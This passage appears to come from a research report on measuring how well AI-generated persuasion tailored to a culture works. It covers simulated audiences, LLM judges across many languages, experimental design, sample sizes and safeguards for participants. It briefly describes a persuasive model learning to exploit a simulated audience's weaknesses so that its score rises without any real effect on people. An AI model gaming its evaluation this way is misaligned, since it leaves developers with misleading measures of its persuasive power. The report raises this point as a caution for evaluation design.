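This evidence covers only short phrases and trivial questions, so it may not apply to a long conversation about vaccination. The checkers also confirmed only that they recognised the variety, which is a lower standard than judging that a member would write the text. About a fifth of the African American English group did not notice the intended difference between the agents, judging by the numbers left in the analysis. A more accurate imitation might have done better, but it would not have satisfied those who objected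 to the imitation itself.

Writers' opinions of a tool can also be a poor guide to its effect on readers. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, asked bilingual writers to produce advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund in English and Spanish with help from Llama 3.1 8B, which performed worse in Spanish on most of their checks. The 16 writers who began in Spanish asked the English assistant for drafts 10 times in total, compared with 28 times for the 16 who began in English. Both groups had the same English assistant, so using the Spanish one first seems to have made writers less willing to rely on it.

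Readers' donations did not reflect this. In a second experiment, 720 people in the United States each read an advertisement or the charity's mission statement in their native language and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Average donations did not differ detectably by whether the writers had started in English or Spanish, or by whether people, the model or both together had written the advertisement. With about 80 donors for each kind of text, a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

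Donors could not tell which advertisements involved AI, but their guesses were related to how much they gave. Spanish-speaking women who thought AI had written the text gave £0.73 on average, compared with £0.94 among those who thought a person had. Biswas and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so women who disliked an advertisement may instead have given less and then guessed that AI wrote it. If the belief itself reduces donations, even a text that members of the group rate as fully authentic could become less persuasive once readers suspect AI wrote it.

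## Whether simulated audiences and model judges can replace people

Reliably measuring a tailoring gain of 3 or 4 points takes roughly 1,500 people, so a developer who wanted results for 40 cultures would need about 60,000 participants, as well as translators and local ethics approval. Some researchers have a language model play the audience instead, or use one to score the text. Both methods are cheap and can help developers reject bad drafts, but neither has yet been shown to measure a gain that small.

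### How the two methods work

Simulated experiments, which researchers often call silicon sampling, follow the same steps as human ones. The researcher writes a short profile of each participant, such as "a 34-year-old Hindu mother of two in Lucknow." The model receives the profile, then a message (or nothing, for the control group), then a survey question, and returns a number. The researcher repeats this for thousands of profiles and compares the group averages. If half the profiles come with an appeal for the HPV vaccine tailored to the audience and half with an untailored one, the difference between the two averages is the simulated tailoring gain.

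A model judge scores the text using a list of criteria and a scale it is given. The criteria might include how natural and convincing the appeal would seem to a devout Hindu parent. Like community members' authenticity ratings, this score describes only the text.

The best evidence for simulated participants comes from the United States. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology describes a study in which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. Combining the predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 from an earlier version of this work, and a similarly high one for unpublished studies that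 could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

More training may improve the method further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on the individual answers of 400,491 people in 210 past experiments. This made simulations more accurate, even for studies the models had not seen.

However, GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how effects differed between demographic groups, and cultural tailoring depends on those differences. A model could rank vaccine messages well for Americans as a whole but fail to predict which one would work better for Hindus than for Muslims.

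### Naming the country and changing the language

*Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin, 2024) describes an early cross-cultural test. It used an earlier experiment in which 7,286 people in 14 European countries and Israel read a news article predicting economic decline. One version was purely factual, and the others blamed political elites, immigrants or both. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the article and wanted to act on it. Kwok and colleagues put each participant's background and feelings of deprivation into a half-finished questionnaire and had GPT-3.5 fill in the ratings.

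Another test measured how often the model placed a country on the same side of the international average as people's real answers did. Without the country's name, it did so 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Naming the country raised this to 70%. When the prompt was also written in the participants' native language, the match got worse and was no longer significantly better than chance.

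Those percentages concern how strongly each country agreed overall, not how much the article persuaded people there. For the effects of the article's framing and of deprivation, naming the country raised agreement only from 62% to 64%. The effect sizes were also far off, as these estimates in points on the seven-point persuasion scale show.

| Influence on the persuasion rating | People | GPT-3.5 |
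|---|---|---|
| Article blames political elites | +0.07 | +0.57 |
| Article blames immigrants | −0.11 | −0.75 |
| One more point of felt deprivation | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Participant lives in Greece | +1.11 | +0.22 |
| Participant lives in Sweden | −0.78 | −0.04 |

GPT-3.5 exaggerated the effect of blaming elites about eightfold, did not account for deprivation, and understated the differences between countries. The model is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

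### Tests of newer models

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer 42 survey questions as people in 30 European countries. Adding the country to a profile of age and sex raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more detail to the profiles did not consistently improve the results, and the models could barely predict how individuals within a country differed. Averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries gave more accurate estimates than the models did.

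*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested changes in opinion and behaviour, whereas Wang tested opinions. Its human data came from 59,508 people in 62 countries, who had received one of 11 climate interventions or none. Three lightweight language models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. The models' error is more than twice the typical gain from cultural tailoring. Much of it came from a task that measured real effort to get trees planted, so the error would have been smaller on attitudes alone.

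When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from similar people, the predictions for individuals improved, but the error in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. A simulated population can therefore give realistic survey answers and still react to a message differently from real people.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In an experiment with 4,003 Americans, one group read that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. This raised people's estimates of public support for climate action by 0.35 standard deviations, but it raised the estimates of Claude's simulated participants by only 0.07. GPT-4 had overestimated effects, so no single correction factor would work for every model and topic.

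Their other experiment covered 3,361 people in 11 countries and used local-language materials. A similar message raised people's intention to discuss climate change by 0.03 standard deviations, and the simulation gave 0.04. The human effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so a simulation that showed no effect would also have been consistent with the human result.

Models are also poor at judging which arguments change minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. The models judged whether each reply had changed the poster's mind. Half of the replies had, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time.

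The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. If that also holds outside this mostly English-speaking forum, simulations could miss the advantage that emotional appeals seem to have in more collectivist countries.

The choice of simulated audience can change which model looks most persuasive. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), trivial arguments shifted the beliefs of audiences played by language models, but not those of an audience whose beliefs followed a separate probabilistic model. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive with the second audience. A developer could therefore make a model appear safer by changing the simulated audience.

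### Simulated persuasion between cultures

Other researchers have models play both the persuader and the audience. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated speakers from Bangladesh, China, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. They chose eight topics, such as whether adult children must care for their parents, on which these countries disagree according to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. Each speaker had a personal profile. In the fullest version, the program repeated the profile at every turn and had the speakers use their own languages.

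Repeating the profiles made the arguments more concrete. The share of turns with a specific justification rose from 3.9% to 23.4%, or 25.5% when speakers also used their native languages. Speakers used a wider range of persuasive techniques with others from their own country than with foreigners.

Trained human annotators rated the dialogues for qualities such as fluency and coherence, and Ma and colleagues compared the speakers' positions with the survey. When the researchers assigned no position, about 70% of speakers took the side that prevails in their country, compared with about half expected by chance. But no human audience heard the arguments, so the study provides no evidence about which arguments would persuade people in Bangladesh or Japan.

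Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Measuring the Symbolic Power of Languages with LLM-based Multilingual Persuasion Simulation*, asked whether the choice of language affects persuasion. At Kyoto University, they had pairs of GPT-4o agents act out 130 everyday scenarios as people from India, Morocco, Malaysia, Hong Kong or Finland. Each pair repeated the scenario in several local languages. The persuader had up to five rounds to win agreement, and the score was:

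score = 1 ÷ number of rounds needed (or 0 if the other agent never agreed)

Agreement in the second round therefore scores 0.5. Huang and Cheng averaged the scores for each language and subject area, then calculated a Symbolic Power Index:

index = (language's average − average across the country's languages) ÷ standard deviation across those languages

English scored highest in most subject areas in India, and French scored highest in Morocco's economic, educational and technological scenarios. These results fit published research on the prestige of those languages, the only human evidence Huang and Cheng used to check the index. They did not test whether real Indians or Moroccans are easier to persuade in the languages that scored highest.

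The index also differed from that research in places. It ranked Tamil and Telugu too low, and it favoured English for health and safety, where local or official languages usually dominate public communication. A health ministry that relied on the index might promote the HPV vaccine in English to mothers who prefer to read Tamil.

The index also doesn't show how much language matters, because it divides by the standard deviation. Average scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 for three languages produce the same index values as 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10.

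### Model judges in 27 languages

A judge that scores messages in several languages has to apply the same standard in each. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) tested this with four open models and 27 languages, 20 of them African. The judges scored translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5, under nine styles of instruction. Most of the texts were good and written by people. Every judge scored the same texts, so differences between judges' scores could not come from the writing.

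The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in more than a million scores, and the style of instruction for 1.2%. Combinations of judge and style accounted for another 5.6%, so instructions that suit one judge may not suit another. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average from Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points, more than half the scale's range. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may be part of the cause.

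The only comparison with human ratings outside English involved machine translations in African languages. The correlation between model judges' scores and human ratings ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and instructions. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their scores the most consistent across languages but did not always bring them closest to human ratings.

None of these tasks involved persuasion, which is probably harder to judge than translation because the right answer depends on the reader. If a judge scores a model's Yoruba appeals lower than its English ones, the difference could come from the judge rather than the appeals. Human ratings of some texts in both languages would show whether it does.

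### Testing a stereotype against itself

In cultural tests, the same beliefs about a group can also shape the message, the audience and the score. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Hindu parents respond to appeals to duty. It writes a tailored message about dharma. When it plays a Hindu mother, the same training leads it to respond well to the message, and when it acts as judge, it gives the message a high score. This could happen even if real Hindu mothers found the message patronising.

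Ma and colleagues built a version of this loop into their simulation. A monitoring model checked each statement against the "typical perspectives" of the speaker's country and had the speaker revise any that conflicted. This keeps the characters consistent, but it also removes people who disagree with their neighbours, who are often the people a persuader most wants to understand.

Using another company's model as the audience may not help much. Chen and colleagues found that the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. Agreement among people doesn't prove that they are right, either. Wang cites research showing that people hold similar ideas about the character of different nationalities even where those ideas don't match measured personality.

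Simulated opinions also tend to be least accurate where human evidence is scarcest. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, compared predictions with data from 64,000 people in 64 countries and found larger errors for countries that appear little in the training data. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports larger errors in poorer and less connected countries. Li and Ji found no consistent link between a country's wealth and how well models estimated the effects of messages, so we can't assume models are accurate in rich countries either.

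Simulated groups also vary less than real ones. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers kept only about 24% of the variance in human answers to the World Values Survey. A simulated Lucknow audience might therefore share one moderate opinion where people in the real city hold several strong ones, and researchers might miss the families whom a message would offend.

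Low variance in simulated responses can also distort effect sizes and sample size estimates. If the simulated responses have 24% of the human variance, their standard deviation is about half its true size, so a gain of 3 points looks about twice as large in standard deviations. A researcher who used the simulated variance to plan a human experiment would recruit about 360 people when the study needed 1,500.

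### A rule for accepting a simulation

A developer can break the loop only with human results that the model has not seen. The developer would run the fitted and unfitted messages with people in several cultures, withhold the results, and have the simulation predict the tailoring gain in each. It should accept the simulation only in cultures where:

|simulated gain − human gain| < |human gain|

The left side is the simulation's error, and the right side is the error from predicting that tailoring adds nothing. A simulation that fails this test is no more accurate than that prediction. In this invented example, gains are in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

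| Invented example | Human gain | Simulated gain | Simulation's error | Error from predicting zero | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture A | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Accept |
| Culture B | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | Reject |
| Culture C | −2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Reject |

In B, the simulation predicts the right direction but overstates the gain so much that a prediction of zero would be more accurate. In C, it would lead the developer to choose a message that puts people off, which could happen if the simulation were built on a stereotype. The simulation succeeds in only one of the three cultures, so the developer would have no good reason to trust it in a fourth.

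The human gains are estimates, so the developer should also allow for sampling error. Shao and colleagues use a stricter test, which a simulation passes if its error plus 1.645 times the standard error is below a margin set in advance. Suppose the margin is 3.7 points, the average gain in the advertising experiments, and 750 people in Culture A read each message, with a standard deviation of 25 points in their answers. If the simulation is large enough to have almost no sampling error of its own, the total is 1 + 2.1 = 3.1 points, and it passes. A prediction of zero totals 6.1 points and fails, so passing the test is informative. With fewer than about 250 people per message, even a perfect prediction would fail.

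By this standard, GPT-4's record on the American experiments is less impressive. Shao and colleagues examined 156 of its predictions and found that 58 were reliably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result. For 42 of those 58, a prediction of zero would also have met that criterion. A margin of 0.20 standard deviations is about 5 points here, larger than the gain a cultural test would usually be designed to detect.

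The human tests should include places as distant as those where the developer plans to rely on the simulation, because success in Canada and Poland would be weak evidence for Nigeria. They should also include messages that seem well suited to an audience but don't persuade it, since a simulation that relies on stereotypes will tend to get those wrong. Published failures are less useful because a model's training data may include them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the American climate experiment in all 20 attempts, although it did not reproduce the key figure.

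A simulation that fails can still help researchers choose which drafts to test on people, as Li and Ji recommend. Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a smaller human sample and correct them statistically, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that the savings may be modest when human behaviour varies a lot.

Even a simulation that passes needs new checks later. Companies can change or retire their models without notice, as Bickley points out, so it is safer to simulate the audience with an open model that the developer can keep unchanged. A persuasive model trained against a simulated audience could also learn to exploit that audience's weaknesses, such as giving in to trivial arguments, which would raise its score without changing its effect on people. After such training, the developer would need new human results before trusting the score.

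## How to design an experiment that isolates cultural tailoring

None of the experiments described so far compared generic, tailored and mismatched messages in more than one country. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by making that comparison in at least two countries, keeping facts, length and quality equal across the messages, and recruiting enough people to detect a gain of a point or two.

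### Five groups in each locale

Suppose researchers run an experiment
 in English in Leeds and in Hindi in Lucknow, using a proposal to require wedding halls and other venues to give leftover food to charity. They randomly assign each participant to one of five groups, or arms, and participants rate their support for the proposal from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

| Arm | What participants read | Leeds | Lucknow |
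|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A text on an unrelated subject | 50 | 58 |
| Generic | The case for the rule in the local language, based on waste, cost and food safety | 60 | 64 |
| Surface | The same case with local names, dishes and wedding scenes | 60 | 65 |
| Deep | The same facts and local details, argued from a value the community holds | 61 | 68 |
| Mismatched | The deep message for the other city, in translation | 57 | 60 |

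Every comparison takes place within one city, so it doesn't matter that support is higher in Lucknow even in the control arm.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Leeds | Lucknow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic − control | Persuasive effect without tailoring | 10 | 6 |
| Surface − generic | Gain from local details | 0 | 1 |
| Deep − surface | Further gain from changing the argument | 1 | 3 |
| Deep − generic | Whole tailoring gain | 1 | 4 |
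| Generic − mismatched | Penalty for a message meant for someone else | 3 | 4 |

In this example, the generic message persuades less in Lucknow and cultural fit adds more there, so supporters of local testing would be right on both counts. If the whole gain from tailoring had been 1 point in both cities, the general view would have been right about tailoring, even though people in Lucknow were harder to persuade. An experiment with only the deep and mismatched arms, like the classic advertising studies, would have found a 4-point difference in Leeds, but 3 of those points are a penalty for the mismatched message.

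Each city's deep message is also the other city's mismatched message, which controls for differences in writing quality. If the Lucknow message is better written, it will do better in Leeds too. Averaging the difference between the deep and mismatched arms across the two cities, here (4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6 points, cancels that advantage, except for any part of it lost in translation. The two messages must also appeal to different values. If people in Leeds find the Lucknow argument as natural as their own, it isn't a mismatched message for them.

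Comparing Leeds with Lucknow can show that the gain from tailoring differs but not why, because the cities also differ in income, schooling and experience with chatbots. Researchers could isolate the effect of language by randomly assigning bilingual people in Lucknow to Hindi or English. To learn whether faith matters more than nationality, they could compare Muslims in Lucknow with Muslims in Leeds and with Hindus in Lucknow.

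### Keeping the messages equal

Extra facts in a tailored message can make the tailoring look more effective than it is. The simplest way to prevent this is to write one list of facts, use all of it in every persuasive message, and vary only the reason given for why the facts matter.

*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) offers a useful model. It tested how an economic recommendation fares when the same source also takes a stance on a moral issue. Some participants read nothing, some read only the recommendation, and others read the same recommendation with the moral stance. Participants gave their own moral views before reading anything, so the message could not influence who counted as agreeing with it. However, an added passage makes a message longer, so in a study of cultural tailoring, the generic message would need a passage of the same length without the cultural content.

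The generic message also has to be strong, because a weak one would make tailoring look more effective than it is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that a strong generic message from a model often persuades nearly as well as a personalised one. Researchers can weaken the generic message by accident if they pick the best of ten tailored drafts but write the generic message only once. Both messages need the same writers, number of drafts and amount of testing.

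A sensible design starts with fixed texts, which researchers can match closely, and then repeats the test with live conversations. In conversation, a model may tailor its arguments even in the generic arm, because the user mentions a temple or because the prompt is in Hindi. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models with four combinations of prompt language and country label to find out which of the two changed the values in their answers. The same check on the generic instructions would show whether switching to Hindi alone changes the argument. That study also fixed the exact version of each model, which is essential when fieldwork lasts weeks and the locales may not all run at once.

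Researchers should report the number of claims and words in each arm's conversations, but they shouldn't simply adjust the results for them. A participant who is already being persuaded may ask more questions, which lead the model to make more claims. Adjusting for those claims would then remove part of the effect or add a new bias.

### Choosing topics and writing the texts

A topic has to matter in every locale and leave people room to change their minds. For part of the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose policies with moderate initial support for this reason. A proposal with moderate support in Leeds may be almost universally popular in Lucknow, so each locale needs its own pilot survey.

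Some topics should be the same in every country, because a difference between countries could otherwise come from the topics, as it could in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. Others should be local disputes, where cultural knowledge can help most. Researchers can compare countries on the shared topics and use the local ones to check whether the shared ones understate the gain from tailoring.

The control text should cover a topic that is unrelated to the one being studied and is not a political issue for the participants. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group talk to a model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Recycling would be too closely related to the topic of a study on food waste, and fluoride in drinking water is a political issue in some places.

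Members of each community should help write the tailored texts from the start. *DIWALI* reports that small open models asked to adapt texts for India often replaced individual items but failed to connect events in a way that would make sense to an Indian reader. A model asked for a deep message may therefore produce a surface one. Researchers who used that message would find no difference between the surface and deep arms and wrongly conclude that deep tailoring doesn't work.

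To prevent this, other community members can rate how well each text fits, without knowing which arm it belongs to. They should also look for cultural references in the generic text, which ought to have few. A handful of raters won't be enough, because people judge cultural fit differently. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), 39 native speakers of English, French or Chinese rated how relevant cultural details in short narratives were to their own setting. Their agreement was modest (κ = 0.376, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and pairs of ratings differed by an average of 1.79 points on a seven-point scale.

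Translation can create a false gain as well. If researchers translate the generic message from English but have someone in Lucknow write the deep one in Hindi, the deep message will probably read better. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in tests of models. Scores on a test written in Chinese correlated at 0.68 with local people's judgements of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for translated tests. This is a reason to write every arm's text in the local language from a shared outline of facts, although those tests did not involve persuasion.

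The mismatched message and the survey questions still need translation. In back-translation, one person translates a text and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. Comparing the result with the original reveals missing facts and changes of meaning but not clumsy style, and a skilled back-translator may unconsciously repair a bad translation. So the researchers should also ask a few local people to read each text aloud and explain it in their own words.

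### Finding participants beyond English-speaking panels

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues showed that a panel company can recruit for live chatbot experiments in ten countries and nine languages. In their second experiment, they kept 2,400 responses and excluded 1,212, about a third of the total, mostly for failing an attention check. This exclusion rate suggests how many extra people to recruit. Attention checks can exclude more people in places where few have taken surveys before, which would make the remaining samples less comparable. Researchers should run the checks before assigning anyone to an arm and report how many people fail in each locale.

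Even a good online panel misses people who are rarely online. Interviewers could reach them by recruiting in markets, clinics and housing districts and lending participants a tablet that plays the messages aloud. They would need to use the same method in every arm and, ideally, with some people in Leeds too. Otherwise, the presence of an interviewer might explain a difference between the cities.

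The survey should record people's faith and denomination, how often they practise and how important religion is to them. Asking about religion just before a message may make people think about the message as believers. Asking a few days earlier, in a separate survey, reduces that risk. Researchers can then randomise separately within each faith so that every arm has the same mix of faiths.

### Opinions, actions and what they cost

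In the petition experiments, there was no detectable link between what changed attitudes and what made people sign, so an experiment on tailoring should measure both attitudes and actions. Attitudes changed most among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose most among those who did. Cultural tailoring could likewise leave opinions unchanged while leading supporters to volunteer, so researchers should report results separately by initial opinion.

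A suitable action for the food proposal might be signing a real petition or directing a small sum to a local food charity. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants send £0.25 to the organisation behind the petition, to an independent charity evaluator or to neither. Including the evaluator separates support for the cause from general generosity, which may differ between countries.

The bonus should be worth about the same amount of work in every locale, for example 15 minutes' pay at a typical local wage. Exchange rates are a poor guide to this. The first petition experiment also varied the bonus at random between £0.50 and £4. Doing the same in each locale would show whether the tailoring gain depends on the money at stake.

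A second survey after about a month would show whether the gain from tailoring lasts. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the tailoring gain fades at the same rate, a gain of 2 points would shrink to about 0.8, which takes more than six times as many people to detect. Most studies could use the follow-up to test whether the whole persuasive effect lasts, but not to measure the tailoring gain precisely.

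People who drop out can distort the results, particularly if they leave because a message offended them. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by assuming that everyone who left after assignment had kept their initial opinion, and their main results hardly changed. The same check is worth running separately for each arm and locale.

### When the same number means different things

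People use rating scales in different ways. Some tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and some avoid the ends of the scale out of modesty or politeness. If these habits, known as response styles, differ between countries, they can create differences where none exist. A simple model of an answer is:

recorded answer = shift + stretch × true opinion

The shift is people's tendency to answer higher or lower than their true opinion. The stretch is how much of the scale they use. In this invented example, the average true opinion in every city is 60 after the generic message and 64 after the deep one.

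| Invented example | Recorded after generic | Recorded after deep | Recorded gain | Gap between anchors | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A: answers match opinions | 60 | 64 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| City B: everyone adds 10 | 70 | 74 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| City C: people avoid the ends | 55 | 57 | 2 | 40 | 4 |

Comparing arms within each city removes the shift, because the shift raises both arms' averages equally. City B therefore has the same gain as city A, although its averages are 10 points higher. The comparison does not remove the stretch. People in city C use only half the scale, so their recorded gain is half the true one, and a researcher could mistake the smaller gain for a cultural difference in persuasion.

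Anchoring questions can help. The survey describes two fictional people, one who campaigns for venues to give away all their leftovers and another who thinks the law should leave venues alone. Participants place both on the same scale they use for themselves. People in A put them 80 points apart and people in C only 40, which reveals the difference in stretch:

corrected gain = recorded gain × (gap in the reference city ÷ gap in this city)

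For C, this gives 2 × 80 ÷ 40 = 4. The correction works only if people in both cities understand the descriptions in the same way and judge fictional people by the standard they apply to themselves. Neither assumption is certain, so researchers should publish the uncorrected gains too. They should also ask the anchoring questions before the message, because the message might change the answers.

Rescaling each country's data by its own highest and lowest values is less reliable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rescaled the length of participants' messages this way because languages differ in how many word fragments they need to express the same thing. This makes countries more comparable, but one participant who writes extremely long messages changes the score of everyone else in that country.

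Scales can also fail because a question means different things in different places. Agreement that "wasting food is wrong" might reflect support for the new rule in Leeds and general piety in Lucknow. To test for measurement invariance, researchers ask several questions about the same attitude. They check whether each question is linked to that attitude equally strongly in every country, and whether people with the same attitude give the same average answer regardless of country. Comparing average support between countries requires both conditions, but comparing gains requires only the first, because a constant difference in answers cancels out when each country's gain is calculated.

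The questions also have to measure the same thing in every arm. Suppose the deep message presents sharing food as a host's duty, and a survey question asks whether hosts have a duty to share food. Readers may agree more simply because they have just read the phrase, without supporting the rule any more than before. The main questions should avoid the vocabulary of all the messages. Measuring actions, such as signing a petition, avoids the need for rating scales.

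### How many people the experiment needs

The number of participants depends on how widely opinions vary and how small a gain the researchers want to detect:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ gain²

SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of the chosen size. With an SD of 25, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people in each of the two arms. Detecting a 1-point gain takes four times as many, or 9,800 per arm.

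Testing whether the gain differs between two countries requires larger groups. Each country has a generic and a deep arm, so the comparison involves four averages, each with random error. The 2 at the start of the formula therefore becomes a 4, and detecting a 2-point difference between the countries' gains needs 4,900 people in each of the four groups.

Asking for people's opinions before the message cuts these numbers considerably. Much of the variation in final opinions comes from differences that existed at the start, and researchers can subtract the part that earlier answers predict. If r is the correlation between the answers before and after, the required number shrinks to:

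people with a prior measure = people without it × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

| Target | People per group | With a prior measure (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 points in one locale | 2,450 | 882 |
| Gain of 1 point in one locale | 9,800 | 3,528 |
| Difference of 2 points in gain between two locales | 4,900 | 1,764 |

Researchers long avoided asking people the same question before and after a treatment, for fear that they would stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results with much greater precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163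 American adults. Three of their experiments gave different groups different messages, as a tailoring experiment would, and they ran each in three samples. In all nine cases, however, the effect was smaller when people were also asked beforehand, typically by about a quarter, although only three of the reductions were individually significant.

A prior measure is still worthwhile even if it shrinks a gain of 2 points to 1.5. Detecting the smaller gain takes about 1,570 people per arm, compared with 2,450 to detect the full 2 points without a prior measure. The saving depends on the correlation between the prior measure and the outcome, which may be lower for unfamiliar topics or for people who rarely take surveys. At a correlation of 0.5, a prior measure reduces the sample needed to detect a given gain by only 25%, so each locale's pilot should measure the correlation before researchers settle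 on a sample size.

Some arms can be smaller than others. With a correlation of 0.8, the researchers could put 1,764 people in each of the generic and deep arms in each locale, and 882 in each of the other three. The total for Leeds and Lucknow would be about 12,300 people, or about 22,000 to allow for the prior measure shrinking the gain by a quarter. Before collecting data, the researchers should name the comparison between generic and deep as the main one. Treating three comparisons as equally important, with a stricter test to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, would take about a third more people.

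Yes-or-no outcomes need larger samples. If about half of participants sign a petition, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so detecting 2 extra signatures per 100 people takes 9,800 people per arm. Prior opinions usually predict signing less well than they predict later opinions, so adjusting for them reduces the required sample by less.

The number of topics also matters, because tailoring may help with one proposal and not another. Suppose the true gain varies between topics with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the estimated variation between studies of religious wording. With six topics and the sample sizes above, the experiment could reliably detect an average gain of about 3.4 points or more for topics of that kind. Unlimited participants would lower this minimum only to about 2.7 points, while using 24 topics with the original number of participants would lower it to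 about 2.4. Extra money may therefore be better spent on new topics and texts than on more participants.

These sample sizes also make a null result informative. If the estimated gain is zero, its 95% confidence interval will run from about −1.4 to 1.4 points for the topics tested. That would rule out a gain of 2 points, which a study with 100 people per arm could not do.

### Protecting the participants

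Researchers who run experiments on cultural persuasion look for ways to influence people through what they hold dear. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm to participants is indefensible, and they reserved more adversarial instructions for conversations with simulated users. Even if simulations predict effects on people poorly, they are a good way to find out whether a model invents scripture or insults another community.

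The topic should be harmless whichever way opinions move. The food proposal meets this requirement, but vaccination does not, because a mismatched message might put parents off a vaccine that protects their daughters. Voting, conversion, relations between faiths and the treatment of minorities are also unsuitable for a first experiment. The mismatched message should be written for people in a distant place, not for a rival group nearby. Showing Hindus in Lucknow an appeal written for their Muslim neighbours could add to local tensions, and a bad reaction might come from those tensions instead of a poor cultural fit.

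The model should not pose as a priest, imam or other religious authority, or invent an endorsement from one. It can refer to a religious community's teaching if scholars from that community have checked the wording and interpretation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues set a similar limit by telling participants they were talking to a chatbot and instructing it not to claim human characteristics such as a body or emotions.

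Informed consent is difficult because telling participants the purpose of the experiment can change the result. In the petition experiments, the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and the researchers told participants afterwards. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure with 1,500 people in the UK, using the same chatbot in all three arms, and found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. A tailoring experiment can accept that loss because the tailored and generic arms remain comparable if everyone reads the same statement that some texts try to change opinions. The warning may still shrink the gain from tailoring.

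Participants must be free to skip questions about religion, and researchers should store the answers separately from names and contact details. In places where leaving a faith or belonging to a minority is dangerous, it may be safer not to collect these answers. Signing a petition under one's own name can also be risky, so an anonymous donation may be a better measure of action in some countries.

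After the experiment, participants should learn which kind of message they read, how it tried to influence them and the best arguments on the other side. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and written text followed by a compulsory quiz, which is better than a page people can click past. A full explanation straight after the message would interfere with the follow-up survey a month later. If the topic is harmless and the texts are accurate, researchers can reasonably delay the details until after that survey, provided they tell people at the start that an explanation will follow and also send it to those who drop out. If a live model makes a false claim, researchers should correct it immediately.

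A research ethics committee in each country should review the plan. Members of the communities involved should also review it and be able to veto a text. Outsiders may not realise that a proverb is insulting or that a verse has become a political slogan. Review by the company that built the model is no substitute, because the company has an interest in the result.

Researchers in this field often release their materials, as Liu and colleagues did with their questionnaires, code and data, which lets others check the work. But a collection of the most effective appeals to each faith would also be useful to scammers and propagandists. The team could publish the survey questions, generic texts, fact counts, authenticity ratings and anonymised results, and show the best-performing tailored texts and their prompts only to reviewers and vetted researchers. It should also avoid repeatedly rewriting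 the deep messages to make them as persuasive as possible, since measuring the tailoring gain requires only a good message.

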